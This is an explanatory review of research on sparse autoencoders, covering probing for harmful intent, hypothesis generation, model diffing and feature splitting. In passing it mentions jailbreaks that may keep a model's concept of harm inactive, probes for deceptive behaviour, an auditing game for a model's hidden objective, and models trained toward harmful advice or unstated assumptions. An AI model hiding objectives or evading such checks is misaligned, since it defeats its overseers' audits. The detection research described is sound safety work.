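Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent. The people who built the datasets decided what counted as harmful, and their decisions may correspond to a complicated mixture of many concepts in the model. A linear probe could combine all of these, while a probe on a few latents could not, even if the SAE were perfect. Smith and colleagues consider this the explanation that would suggest a fundamental problem with SAEs, because people want to detect things like harmful intent. They also note that the linear probe generalised surprisingly well if the concept merely reflected the labellers' values. One test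 would be to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests of every type. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, since directions from linear probes are often poor for steering.

Another possibility is that Gemma represents the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. The SAE might lack some of the necessary directions, or have latents that only roughly match them. If so, better training should help, and further training on chat data did close about half the gap. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues also fit this explanation. Among SAEs from the same collection, those with a higher L0, which usually lose less information, generally made better probes, while width mattered little.

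The SAE might instead have found the model's own concept, which differs from the one in the labels. The commenter imagined a concept of "schmarmful" intent that has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the dataset defines it. A latent for this concept would get some labels wrong, but it might better predict what the model will do. The DeepMind test could have exposed this kind of difference, because a disguised request kept its "harmful" label even when the jailbreak succeeded. If jailbreaks work by keeping the model's own concept of harm inactive, a latent for that concept would miss those requests. The commenter suggested testing whether a probe can predict refusals. Researchers could train an SAE probe and a linear probe on the harm labels, then compare how well they predict what the model does. If the SAE probe predicted the model's behavior better but the labels worse, it would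 be much more plausible that the SAE had found the model's own concept.

Finally, classifiers that use only a few concepts may not generalise better. An SAE can have latents for the true signal and also for spurious patterns, such as the question-mark latent that exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data. The training data may not favour the right latents. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on models of board games, where researchers know the true concepts.

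Removing spurious latents helped only modestly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it, but it should have closed most of the gap if those latents were the main problem. DeepMind's team had already removed the spurious patterns it knew about from its data.

### Twenty narrow latents

An SAE can also lose because its latents are too narrow, even when each one is accurate and easy to understand. Suppose the training data contains 20 equally common types of harmful request, such as burglary and poisoning, and the SAE has one latent for each. A probe with one latent catches 5% of the harmful requests, a probe with five catches 25%, and a probe with all 20 catches every one. If somebody then asks for help with blackmail, which was not in the training data, the request activates a twenty-first latent. The probe misses it because no harmful request in the training data activated that latent.

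A linear probe may catch it if all the types have something in common in the activations. Let the direction for type *i* be

dᵢ = 0.6s + 0.8uᵢ

where *s* is a direction shared by all harmful requests and *u*ᵢ is specific to the type. All of these have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Suppose a request of type *i* has activations *d*ᵢ, while harmless requests are at zero along all these directions. The difference in means between harmful and harmless training examples is then

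w = 0.6s + 0.04(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀)

Averaging nearly removes the specific parts but keeps the shared part. A probe with these weights gives each familiar type a score of 0.36 + 0.032 = 0.392, blackmail a score of 0.36, and harmless requests a score of 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.36 therefore catches blackmail and all the familiar types without flagging harmless requests.

The result depends on the shared direction. If each type had only its own direction *u*ᵢ, the familiar types would score 0.05 and blackmail would score 0, so the linear probe would miss blackmail too.

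The sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning a latent for *s*. Representing a burglary request with the single latent *d*ᵢ adds 1 to the sum of activation values, while separate latents for *s* and *u*ᵢ would add 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and give exactly the same reconstruction. The penalty therefore favors building the general concept into 20 narrow latents, with no latent for the concept itself.

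Similarly, the "living room" latent was nearly perfect in English but did not activate on the French phrase. However, this is only one latent, and nobody has shown that narrow latents caused the SAE probes to lose on harmful requests.

### What the reconstructions add

DeepMind's probes on SAE reconstructions help to separate these explanations, because they don't have to choose a few latents. The reconstruction is x̂ = *Dz* + *d*, so a linear probe with weights *v* computes

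v · x̂ = (Dᵀv) · z + v · d

The reconstruction is a weighted sum of all the latents. In the blackmail example, the twenty-first latent is active and its direction includes the shared direction *s*, so the reconstruction is exact. A linear probe trained on reconstructions therefore detects the request, just as one trained on the original activations does. If narrow latents were the only problem, probes on reconstructions should do as well as ordinary linear probes.

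The reconstruction probe nearly matched the ordinary one on familiar prompts but fell behind on unfamiliar ones. Restricting probes to a few latents cannot explain this gap. Neither can a difference between the model's concept and the labels, as long as the reconstruction keeps the information that the ordinary probe uses. The result is good evidence that the SAE lost or distorted something relevant, but it doesn't show whether this was a single concept of harmful intent or part of a mixture of concepts.

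It also leaves open whether the information was gone. Perhaps it was still in the reconstructions, but the training examples led the probe to a slightly different direction that didn't generalise. Researchers could check by taking the original probe's weights *v* and splitting its score into two parts:

v · x = v · x̂ + v · (x − x̂)

The last term comes from the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If this term is consistently higher for harmful requests on the OOD set, then the original probe was using information that the SAE had discarded. Another check would be to train a new probe on the reconstructed activations from OOD prompts. If it classified held-out prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, the reconstructions would have kept most of the information.

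Comparing the same three probes can show how much of the performance gap comes from each source. The difference between an ordinary linear probe and a reconstruction probe is the performance lost by using the SAE's imperfect copy of the activations. The difference between the reconstruction probe and a probe on a few latents is roughly the performance lost by restricting the classifier. Better SAEs could reduce the first loss, but in the blackmail example the second would remain even with a perfect reconstruction.

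### A test with the right directions

To test whether a perfect SAE could win, researchers need data whose true concepts they know. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations by adding up a few active concepts, with more concepts than dimensions. The label was whether one particular concept's value exceeded 0.5. The OOD data contained the same concepts in new combinations. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test data paired 1 with 3. A classifier that had learned to use concept 2 as a clue to concept 1 would then fail.

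They compared SAEs with an older method, which does without an encoder. For each input, it searches for a sparse set of values *z* that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

When the researchers supplied the true directions as *D*, a simple classifier on the resulting values was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When the method also had to learn the directions, it scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more concepts. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

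Linear probes have trouble here because of superposition. Even when a concept has its own direction in the activations, interference from other concepts can prevent any linear probe from reading it reliably. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which falls between these two figures.

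The researchers then kept an SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with the search. This barely helped, so the main problem was that the SAE had learned the wrong directions. More training data didn't fix that problem either, although it helped the older method.

These results count against the view that a sparse code can never generalise better than a linear probe. They also make it more plausible that real SAEs lose because they failed to learn the right directions. But the label in this experiment was designed to depend on a single concept, and harmful intent may depend on several. The linear probe also had plenty of room for improvement, whereas DeepMind's was almost perfect, so interference can't have made it much harder to read harmful intent from Gemma.

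On eight text classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search method with learned directions averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Its lead over the probe is very small. The test data were also of the same kind as the training data, so the results are weak evidence about out-of-distribution performance.

### The exchange between McGrath, Nanda and Marks

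After DeepMind published its results, several researchers argued about them on X, and Marks copied the exchange into the discussion under the post. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, was puzzled by the decision to move away from SAEs. He preferred the term "interpreter models" because he cared about the goal, not the particular method. (*Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) used the term for the SAEs Goodfire had trained on Llama-3-8B.) Interpreter models excited him because he thinks unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, is the only way to learn something new.

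Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that people had hoped SAEs would represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely, as well as find things nobody had anticipated. He still thought SAEs were promising for that last purpose. The probing experiment was meant to test the other hopes, and he thought a complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better.

Marks disagreed that the experiment tested those hopes. He thought that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable latents, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. This claim isn't specific to SAEs, and he thought the arguments for it had been fairly weak to begin with.

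Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed, researchers had found many defects in SAEs, and the few successes seemed niche or were in discovery. The DeepMind post also mentions that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. But Nanda maintained that the probing result counted against SAEs. He would have been happy if they had done almost as well as the linear probe, but a large gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

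The blackmail example supports Marks's narrower point that losing to a linear probe is not enough to show that an SAE's latents are inaccurate or incomplete. The SAE in the example has a perfect reconstruction and a clear label for every latent, and it still loses. But Nanda's argument about usefulness doesn't depend on why the SAE lost. Someone who needs to detect harmful requests has no use for an SAE that detects them less well than a probe, even if its set of concepts is perfect. Nanda also has some evidence from the reconstruction results that DeepMind's SAEs were incomplete.

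Marks accepted much of Nanda's other evidence but thought some of it should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. He doesn't count a probe as an interpretability method if it serves only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction. When such a probe beats an SAE, he concludes that the task needed less interpretability than people had thought. Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the post, said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but that SAEs had still achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

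Marks then described a test he would consider fair, in which a person uses her understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use. This could change the result in the blackmail example, because someone reading the labels could include the blackmail latent even though no training example had activated it. She would be adding knowledge that the training data lacked. She couldn't add it directly to a linear probe, which has no labelled parts, but she could write some blackmail requests and retrain the linear probe with them.

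SAEs would be more valuable where such examples are hard to write. Marks's example is a model that might be telling people what it thinks is correct or what *they* think is correct. If the two nearly always coincide in the available data, a probe can't learn the difference, but a person might tell them apart by looking at the latents. Another participant doubted that this would often arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data.

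Evidence on this fairer test is limited. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues resembles it, except that a language model judged the latents and could only remove them from a list of eight. Marks's own example is SHIFT, which removed a profession classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

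## What have sparse autoencoders discovered that nobody specified in advance?

The concepts in the probing tests, such as harmful intent and living rooms, all had names before anyone trained a probe or looked for a latent. Peng and colleagues think the difference between these known-concept tasks and conceptual discovery explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. In a known-concept task, the researcher supplies the concept to detect, such as the names of basketball players, whereas in conceptual discovery the researcher supplies a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method has to return concepts that answer it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods on known-concept tasks but are powerful tools for conceptual discovery.

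They argue that SAEs lose information that a probe can use, and that prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions. But they consider probes and prompts poorly suited to listing unknown concepts that meet some criterion, whereas an SAE supplies a list long enough to be expressive and short enough to search. Mistakes in the list also matter less, because a researcher can test a candidate concept without the latent that suggested it.

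"Unknown" has a modest meaning here. A researcher may be very familiar with the concept of surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks on headlines. Finding a new link like this, between a familiar concept and an outcome, is one kind of discovery. Another is finding a new fact about how a model works, such as that it picks a rhyme before it starts the line. The most ambitious kind is finding a concept that people did not have before. There is a lot of evidence that SAEs can find links, some evidence that they and related methods can find facts about models, and hardly any evidence that they have given people new concepts.

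### Headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews

The most detailed evidence about links comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It starts from a collection of texts, each with an outcome such as a star rating. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a small TopK SAE on these lists. The latents therefore describe the texts rather than the workings of a language model under study.

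Next, a regression predicts the outcome from the latents. The researchers increase a penalty on its weights until only 20 latents have nonzero weights. For each of these, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes what sets the first group apart. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the latent's activity. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

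Movva and colleagues prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let *S* be the difference between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent, ignoring the sign. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share of texts on which the latent is off)

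Precision here is how often the latent is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the latent is active. Suppose the average outcome differs by 0.30 depending on whether a latent is active, precision and recall are both 0.9, and both shares are 0.95. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the average outcome must differ by at least 0.19 depending on whether the description applies. This bound lets the researchers search among latents, which takes little compute, and run a language model on the texts only for the few they select.

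They tested the method on three collections. The first contained pairs of headlines for the same article, which the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random. The others were Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. For each collection, GPT-4o mini read texts not used in the search and marked which of the 20 descriptions applied. The researchers then predicted the outcome from all 20 in a single regression and counted those that contributed significantly, using a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Because the regression includes all the descriptions, a method gains little by proposing the same idea twice.

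HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and asks a language model to describe its neurons. HypoGeniC is the closest to simply asking a language model for hypotheses. It shows the model labelled examples along with the request, then asks for new hypotheses based on the examples that the old ones got wrong. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, along with the cost of one run on the speeches.

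| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs' advantage was large on headlines and fairly small on reviews, where HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better overall. But some of HypoGeniC's hypotheses nearly restated a low rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the experience. HypotheSAEs produced hypotheses about food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices.

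The SAE lost information here too. On headlines, a classifier using all the SAE's latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one using the original embeddings. That would be a serious defect in a detector, but people can't read hypotheses directly from embeddings. Peng and colleagues report that selecting features directly from the embeddings gave worse hypotheses.

Simpler methods found some of the same links. Two of the most quotable results on headlines are that surprise attracts clicks and that questions to the reader reduce them. NLParam found both, and HypoGeniC found the one about questions. In the speeches, BERTopic also found that Republicans talked more about immigration and made more procedural requests. HypotheSAEs mostly added breadth. Its other significant findings on headlines included that environmental issues and actions that help a community reduced clicks, and none of the other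 methods reported these.

Movva and colleagues also compared their results with earlier research on the same data, in which economists had published 300 short phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 when the researchers added 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs. When they controlled for the phrases, 28 of the 33 hypotheses remained significant. The hypotheses were also easier to understand. For example, the economists listed "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether Democrats were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was that Democrats criticise the oil industry.

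For headlines, the baseline was five hypotheses that other researchers had obtained from a language model and checked with human annotators. Adding the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. These 15 add to what researchers had reported, although an experienced headline writer might not have found all of them surprising.

Other teams have used the same approach. Peng and colleagues describe one that compared two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another team studied data that developers use to train models on human preferences, looking for what predicts which of two chatbot answers people choose. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer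 would want to know about either pattern but might well not have thought to check for it.

### Asking language models for hypotheses

The comparison with HypoGeniC could have been more demanding. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o mini, both to propose hypotheses and to check them, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to describe its latents. Movva and colleagues gave the competing methods up to 50 times the budget of their own, but a larger budget doesn't make a weak model propose better hypotheses.

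*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, February 2026) describes ExperiGen, a stronger version of simply asking a language model. It uses two language-model agents and no SAE. One agent proposes a hypothesis. The other chooses how to measure it, which other variables to control for and which statistical test to use, then writes and runs the code. The first agent revises the hypothesis based on the result, and the process repeats for several rounds. Hypotheses that pass go into a bank, which the first agent consults before proposing a new one.

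One example is the question of what makes a counterargument persuasive. Suppose longer counterarguments persuade more people. They also tend to cite more evidence, so the next step is to test whether length still matters after controlling for citations. Nobody would think of running that test before seeing the first result. HypotheSAEs selects all its latents in one step, so it has no stage where one result can prompt the next test.

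Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. Its hypotheses were also 7 to 17 percentage points more predictive on average across ten tasks. Data scientists who reviewed the results judged fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's discoveries to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. Professors rated 88% of 25 sampled hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel. In an experiment with a large consumer brand, changes based on the hypotheses increased form sign-ups by 344%.

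This is the best evidence so far that a method without an SAE can discover more links than one with an SAE. But it compares whole procedures, and much of the advantage may come from repeated testing. An agent could also start from a list of SAE latents and refine them, and the comparison doesn't show whether that would do better.

Sengupta and colleagues also found a problem with one of the results on congressional speeches. According to HypotheSAEs, speeches containing the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican than those without it. Members use the phrase to move business along, which is largely the majority party's job, and in other sessions of Congress the effect reversed. Republicans held the majority throughout 2005–07, so more speeches from that Congress could never have exposed the mistake. The link was real and held up on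 new texts, but "Republicans say this" was a poor description of it. (BERTopic found the same pattern, so the fault doesn't lie with the SAE.)

Researchers can fix this while still using SAEs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that any statistical model can do the selecting in HypotheSAEs, including one that controls for variables the researcher names. But the researcher has to name the majority party as a possible confounder and needs data from sessions in which the other party held the majority.

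SAEs have one statistical advantage over agents, which is that researchers can count the hypotheses they are testing. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that if researchers use an SAE already trained on other texts, that training generated the hypotheses. The full list therefore exists before anyone looks at the outcome, and researchers can correct for its length. With 65,536 latents, the strictest standard correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000008. The hypotheses that an agent implicitly considers as it reads results and revises its ideas are much harder to count. ExperiGen corrects for the number of attempts to refine one idea, but not for the number of ideas it starts with.

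### Comparing the answers of different models

SAEs can also help people find unexpected differences between language models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass the models' answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of its SAE's 65,536 latents are active anywhere in each answer. They then look for latents that are active in a larger share of one model's answers than another's. The method needs only the models' text, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

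Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to compare Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of the time. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. As baselines, they had a language model read pairs of answers, list the differences, and summarise or cluster them. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the baselines' and cost between a half and an eighth as much to generate.

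They also tested for unexpected correlations in a collection of texts. They hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian with a lot of emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and the rest argued for conservative economic policies in an academic tone. For each pair of latents *i* and *j*, the researchers calculated

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

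where *p*(*i*) is the share of texts on which latent *i* is active and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share on which both are. The result is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they are only ever active together. Related latents such as "dog" and "pet" also get high scores, so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

The SAE method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and was asked to list up to ten correlations found them in some cases, but missed them in others when the researchers only shuffled the texts. This makes sense because noticing a pattern in ten texts out of 1,000 is mostly counting, and an SAE makes it possible to count tens of thousands of things at once. On real data, a person still has to decide which of the top pairs are interesting.

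The same team examined the training data of Tulu-3, an openly documented language model. They found that maths prompts in a particular format had taught the model to add the phrase "I hope it is correct" to its answers. Anyone who suspected this could have confirmed it in seconds with a text search, but nobody had an obvious reason to.

The comparison between models had a different result two months later. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved both the language-model baseline and the SAE method, tested them on the same 1,000 prompts from real users, and checked the resulting hypotheses on 500 further prompts. The two methods' hypotheses were about equal in how often they applied, how reliably they identified the right model, and how interesting they were. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract, and the checks on the original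 data confirmed more of them. Nanda co-authored both this paper and Jiang and colleagues', so the different result did not simply come from a rival group.

One test used a model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more generally. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The baseline reported advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one of the SAE's hypotheses was about connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harm. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Only the baseline detected that the retrained model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method may have missed this because it records whether a latent was active in an answer, and there may be no latent that represents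 the answer's total length.

In another test, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its responses to the test prompts, and neither method found it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a method restricted to outputs can't find an unstated assumption like this, but that someone with access to the model's internal activity plausibly could. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence about SAEs as tools for analysing text, but it doesn't test what an SAE trained on the model being investigated might reveal.

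The third test compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, including an increase in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. The SAE method did better on fine detail, and only it directly showed that the newer version used more mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for fine details and language models for broader patterns of behaviour.

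### How a model rhymes and adds

Discovering a fact about a model's workings is harder, since texts alone may not reveal it. Peng and colleagues take their main examples from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses a close relative of the SAE called a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has many latents but only a few are active at a time. It predicts the output of a later part of the network instead of reconstructing its input, which makes it easier to follow how one latent contributes to another.

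Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet, using an example whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". The model might have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme, or it might have chosen the word in advance and written the line to lead up to it. They found that a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were already active when the model had written only the first line, which suggested planning. Peng and colleagues point out that the "rabbit" latent had to be narrow to be informative, because one that responded to all animals would not have shown which word the model was planning to use.

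An active latent could still be a by-product that has no effect on the rest of the line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the latents and checked whether the output changed as the explanation predicted. If the model is planning to end the line on "rabbit", for example, removing the "rabbit" latent should make that ending less likely. Peng and colleagues report that these interventions confirmed the explanation.

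The other question was how the model adds 36 and 59. One latent stood for a units digit of 5, and another for problems that add roughly 40 to roughly 50. Together they led to the answer, 95. This could work because if a rough estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, exactly one of them ends in 5. Children learn a different method at school, in which they add the units, carry the one and then add the tens.

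Peng and colleagues mention no comparison with a simpler method in either case. Somebody who already suspected that the model planned its rhymes could have trained a linear probe on couplets the model had written, using its activations at the end of each first line to predict the last word of the second. The couplets themselves would supply the labels. She would also need to compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text of the first line, because "grab it" already makes "rabbit" a likelier ending. The sparse method therefore mainly saved somebody from having to think of the rhyme hypothesis. It helped more with addition, because few people would have trained a probe for "about 40 plus about 50".

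These are the most impressive discoveries that Peng and colleagues describe, but they support SAEs only indirectly. Peng and colleagues use "SAE" to include transcoders, and they acknowledge the difference in a footnote. Similar methods can reasonably be expected to produce similar latents, but one of the paper's two main positive results did not come from an SAE in the strict sense.

### Searching for a hidden objective

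Marks and his colleagues tested discovery more directly with an auditing game, in which teams tried to identify a language model's hidden objective. The game is realistic because a safety auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. SAE-based techniques seemed at first to be the best available, but in the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks listed the game among the cases where a simpler method had turned out to do well.

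The simpler method was semantic search, which retrieves passages by their meaning instead of their exact words. An auditor can search the model's training data for, say, text about how AI systems are supposed to behave. Marks concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and counted this against interpretability in general, not SAEs in particular.

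Semantic search needs the training data, which companies rarely share with outside auditors, and a query, which an auditor can't write without at least a vague idea of where to look. An SAE needs neither, but it does need access to the model's activations, and someone has to pay to train it. Another participant in the discussion thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that avoid this initial cost or need only limited access to the model.

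Linear probes can discover things too, such as the telltale full stops in the ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues studied. Marks described this linear-probe baseline as arguably an interpretability technique itself, and he thought it shifted credit from SAEs to other interpretability methods.

This case also blurs the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw, because it shows that tools other than SAEs can find concepts nobody named. The researchers had labels for the outcome, human or ChatGPT, but none for punctuation, and a linear probe was enough to find it. NLParam similarly trains a network on the outcome and then describes what the network learned.

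### Proteins, and concepts without names

SAEs are most likely to reveal new concepts in fields that people understand poorly. Protein language models are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models are trained on words. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Adams and others that trained SAEs on such models and identified latents that predict properties of a protein, such as thermostability, the ability to keep its shape when heated. These latents suggest hypotheses about how a protein's structure gives rise to its function.

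So far this is the same procedure as for headlines, with stability in place of clicks. If a latent matches a pattern that biologists have catalogued, the discovery is a link between that pattern and stability. If it matches nothing in the catalogue and later experiments show that it matters, biologists will have gained a new concept. Peng and colleagues present the work as promising, but they don't report such an experiment or compare their method with a simpler way to predict stability.

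With text, the usual procedure makes new concepts hard to find. A language model describes each latent in existing words, and researchers prefer latents whose descriptions fit well. A latent for a concept that nobody has named would get a poor description, and researchers would probably discard it or name it after the nearest familiar idea. HypotheSAEs keeps the description that fits best, which helps it find readable hypotheses but makes unfamiliar ones harder to find.

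The descriptions seem to leave something out. On restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of the 20 selected latents, and the best description of a typical latent matched its activity with an F1 score of 0.79. The descriptions also predicted ratings less well than the latents did, with the share of variance explained lower by 0.06. Some of what is missing may be a concept without a name, but Movva and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations, such as mistakes by the language model that applied the descriptions, or that a description either applies or doesn't while a latent can be active to different degrees.

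The nearest thing to a new concept in these studies came from ExperiGen, whose agents produced it without an SAE. After finding that concessions are persuasive, and that it helps to present a problem as a matter of degree, the agents proposed that both work by widening the range of decisions the other person thinks are open to them. Sengupta and colleagues say this idea could not have come from a single pass over the data. It combines familiar words in a new way, which is how people usually form new concepts.

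### A division drawn after the results

Peng and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from bad behaviour, so a tool that is good only for discovery doesn't deserve more attention. They answer that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts, such as which symptoms in medical records predict how a patient will fare, or what information judges use when they decide on bail. The second is that the division is too sharp because SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. They largely accept this and cite several positive results, including the work on choosing better latents for steering. They don't address whether simpler methods might be equally good at discovery.

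Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results it explains. The large negative studies of probing and steering appeared in January and February 2025, HypotheSAEs appeared in February, and the first version of the position paper followed in June. All five of its authors had also written the HypotheSAEs paper. Nanda had already made a similar point in his exchange with Marks. Peng and colleagues openly present their argument as a way to reconcile existing findings, which is legitimate, but those findings can't also test the explanation.

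The strength of the baselines could also explain these results. By 2025, researchers had spent years developing ways to classify text and control models, so SAEs were compared with strong methods on known concepts. Automatic discovery was newer, and SAEs were compared with weaker methods or none. If this explains the difference, SAEs should lose their advantage in discovery as the baselines improve, just as they lost their early advantage in probing.

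Results since June 2025 give some support to both explanations. Jiang and colleagues' test with planted correlations supports Peng and colleagues' explanation, because the language model had a fair chance and was unreliable. Later comparisons by Kempf and colleagues found roughly a draw, and those by Sengupta and colleagues found that the agents did better, as the rival explanation predicts. Overall, SAEs seem to have a real advantage where discovery requires counting many things across many texts at low cost. There is much weaker evidence that they find better hypotheses than a capable language model with time to test its ideas.

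The claim that SAEs are unsuited to acting on known concepts has also become less certain. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs are much better at steering than Wu and colleagues found if researchers label the latents using labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, although this success involves concepts named in advance. The position paper's title has also become milder. The 2025 version, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), advised using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts", but the version published at ICML in 2026 omits the quoted phrase.

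Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thought more of it comes from cases where people know which concept worries them but can't collect data that isolates it, such as when a model might be telling people what they already think. These cases don't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. The concept is known, which by Peng and colleagues' reasoning should favour a probe, but nobody has the labelled examples to train one. The availability of labels would explain the main results about as well as the distinction between known and unknown concepts does. A probe wins on harmful requests, where labels are easy to get. A sparse method succeeded in finding how the model does addition, and nobody could have labelled examples of that method before knowing what it was. The two explanations differ about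 Marks's cases, where the concept is known but there are no labels, and these have had far fewer tests.

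## How far do the concepts found depend on the settings?

Researchers test how much an SAE's latents depend on its settings by training SAEs with different settings and looking for latents that match. They usually calculate the cosine similarity between the latents' directions and count 0.7 or more as a match. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space have a similarity close to zero, so few matches are accidental. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two latents that far apart can represent quite different things.

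### Width

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a wider SAE, it had become three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text, which is an example of feature splitting. If widening an SAE only split latents, narrow and wide SAEs would be compatible, like a national map that shows a city as a dot and a street map that shows its districts. Anyone with the street map can work out where the dot should go. Similarly, the broad base64 latent should be active whenever any of the three narrow ones is. Two SAEs conflict only if no such translation is possible, so that they imply different answers to the same question about the model.

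In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a wide enough SAE would find a canonical list of concepts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and also used two from the Gemma Scope collection.

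Researchers compared two SAE widths by adding latents from the wider SAE to the narrower one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there, and the researchers have to swap it with the narrower SAE's version instead of adding it. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider SAE's rose only from 2.22 to 2.52.

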